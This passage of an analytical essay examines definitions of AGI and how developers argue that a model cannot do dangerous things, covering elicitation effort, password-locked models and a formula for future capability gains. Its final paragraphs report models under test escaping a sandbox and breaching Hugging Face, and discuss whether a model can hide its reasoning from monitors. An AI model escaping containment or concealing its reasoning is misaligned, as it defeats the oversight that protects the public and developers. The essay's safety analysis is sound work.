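Physical tasks are the longest-running exclusion from definitions of AGI. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could joke, fight, understand Shakespeare and "grease a car." Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him and also describes the "coffee test," in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make coffee. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first included such tasks, but most of the field adopted narrower definitions as robotics fell behind.

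The exclusion looks like monster-barring because it followed the failures, but the reasons for it are more respectable. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors," and they said so before anyone tested a new model against their definition. One of Marcus's earlier tasks had been to make a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, but he and Brundage agreed to exclude robotics because they did not want their bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

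Chen and colleagues' example of Hawking supports excluding movement, but not everything physical. Hawking could have told a helper how to make coffee in a strange kitchen. A tester could give a model the same task, with a camera view and a person who follows its instructions literally. If the model gets the coffee made, a robot's failure in the same kitchen is probably due to the robot. If the model sends the helper to the wrong cupboard or fails to account for the empty kettle, the failure is cognitive, and a definition limited to cognitive abilities can't exclude it.

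Whether excluding physical work is fair also depends on the claim's wording. A claim about "any intellectual task" reasonably leaves out greasing a car, but Dario Amodei's phrase "everything a human can do" covers it. Anyone who leaves out physical work should also leave out physical successes, including the safety record of driverless cars.

### When a developer claims that a model cannot

The roles reverse in safety assessment, where a developer may want to release a model on the grounds that it cannot, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls this an inability argument. It must hold for every elicitation method a user might try, so one success refutes it.

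The developer should carry the burden of proof. It can train the model further and remove its safeguards, which outsiders usually can't. It also chooses whether to release the model, and other people bear much of the harm if the claim is wrong. A company that wrongly announces AGI mostly loses some credibility.

The developer's incentives also reverse. A company that wants a record score has good reason to find the best settings, but one that wants to show its model is safe benefits from a careless test. One check is to compare the effort put into each kind of test. If the company used its best harness and highest reasoning effort for the launch benchmarks but a plain prompt for the dangerous tasks, failure on the dangerous tasks is weak evidence that the model can't do them. Researchers can also test their elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities, as in the password-lock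 experiments.

Even a thorough test reflects only the methods of its day. If r is the best score the testers got, P is the level at which the ability becomes dangerous, and g is the factor by which later methods might raise the score, the claim needs

> r × g < P.

Suppose that danger begins at 50% and the model scores 20%. Changing two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and a similar gain would take this model to about 60%, above the danger threshold. Nobody knows the gain g in advance, and it should be larger if attackers can train the model themselves.

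Developers often can't test a dangerous act directly, so they test a simpler task and argue that a model that fails it could not carry out the act. This assumes that every system able to do the harder task can also do the easier one. That is usually true of people, but a model can do research mathematics and still misread a clock. Developers therefore have to show that every way of carrying out the dangerous act requires the simpler task.

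In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. That one escape refuted the claim that the models were unable to escape, however many earlier tests had ended without one. OpenAI said in September, as Fried reported, that Astra still appeared to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. Reading that reasoning to catch bad behaviour depends on another inability claim, that the model cannot hide it, and OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models.

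OpenAI no longer claims that its model is incapable of cyberattacks. It put Astra in its "critical" category, which means the model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The safety argument then depends on whether other users can get around the restrictions. The claim that they cannot is again universal, and the developer has to show how hard someone tried to get around them.
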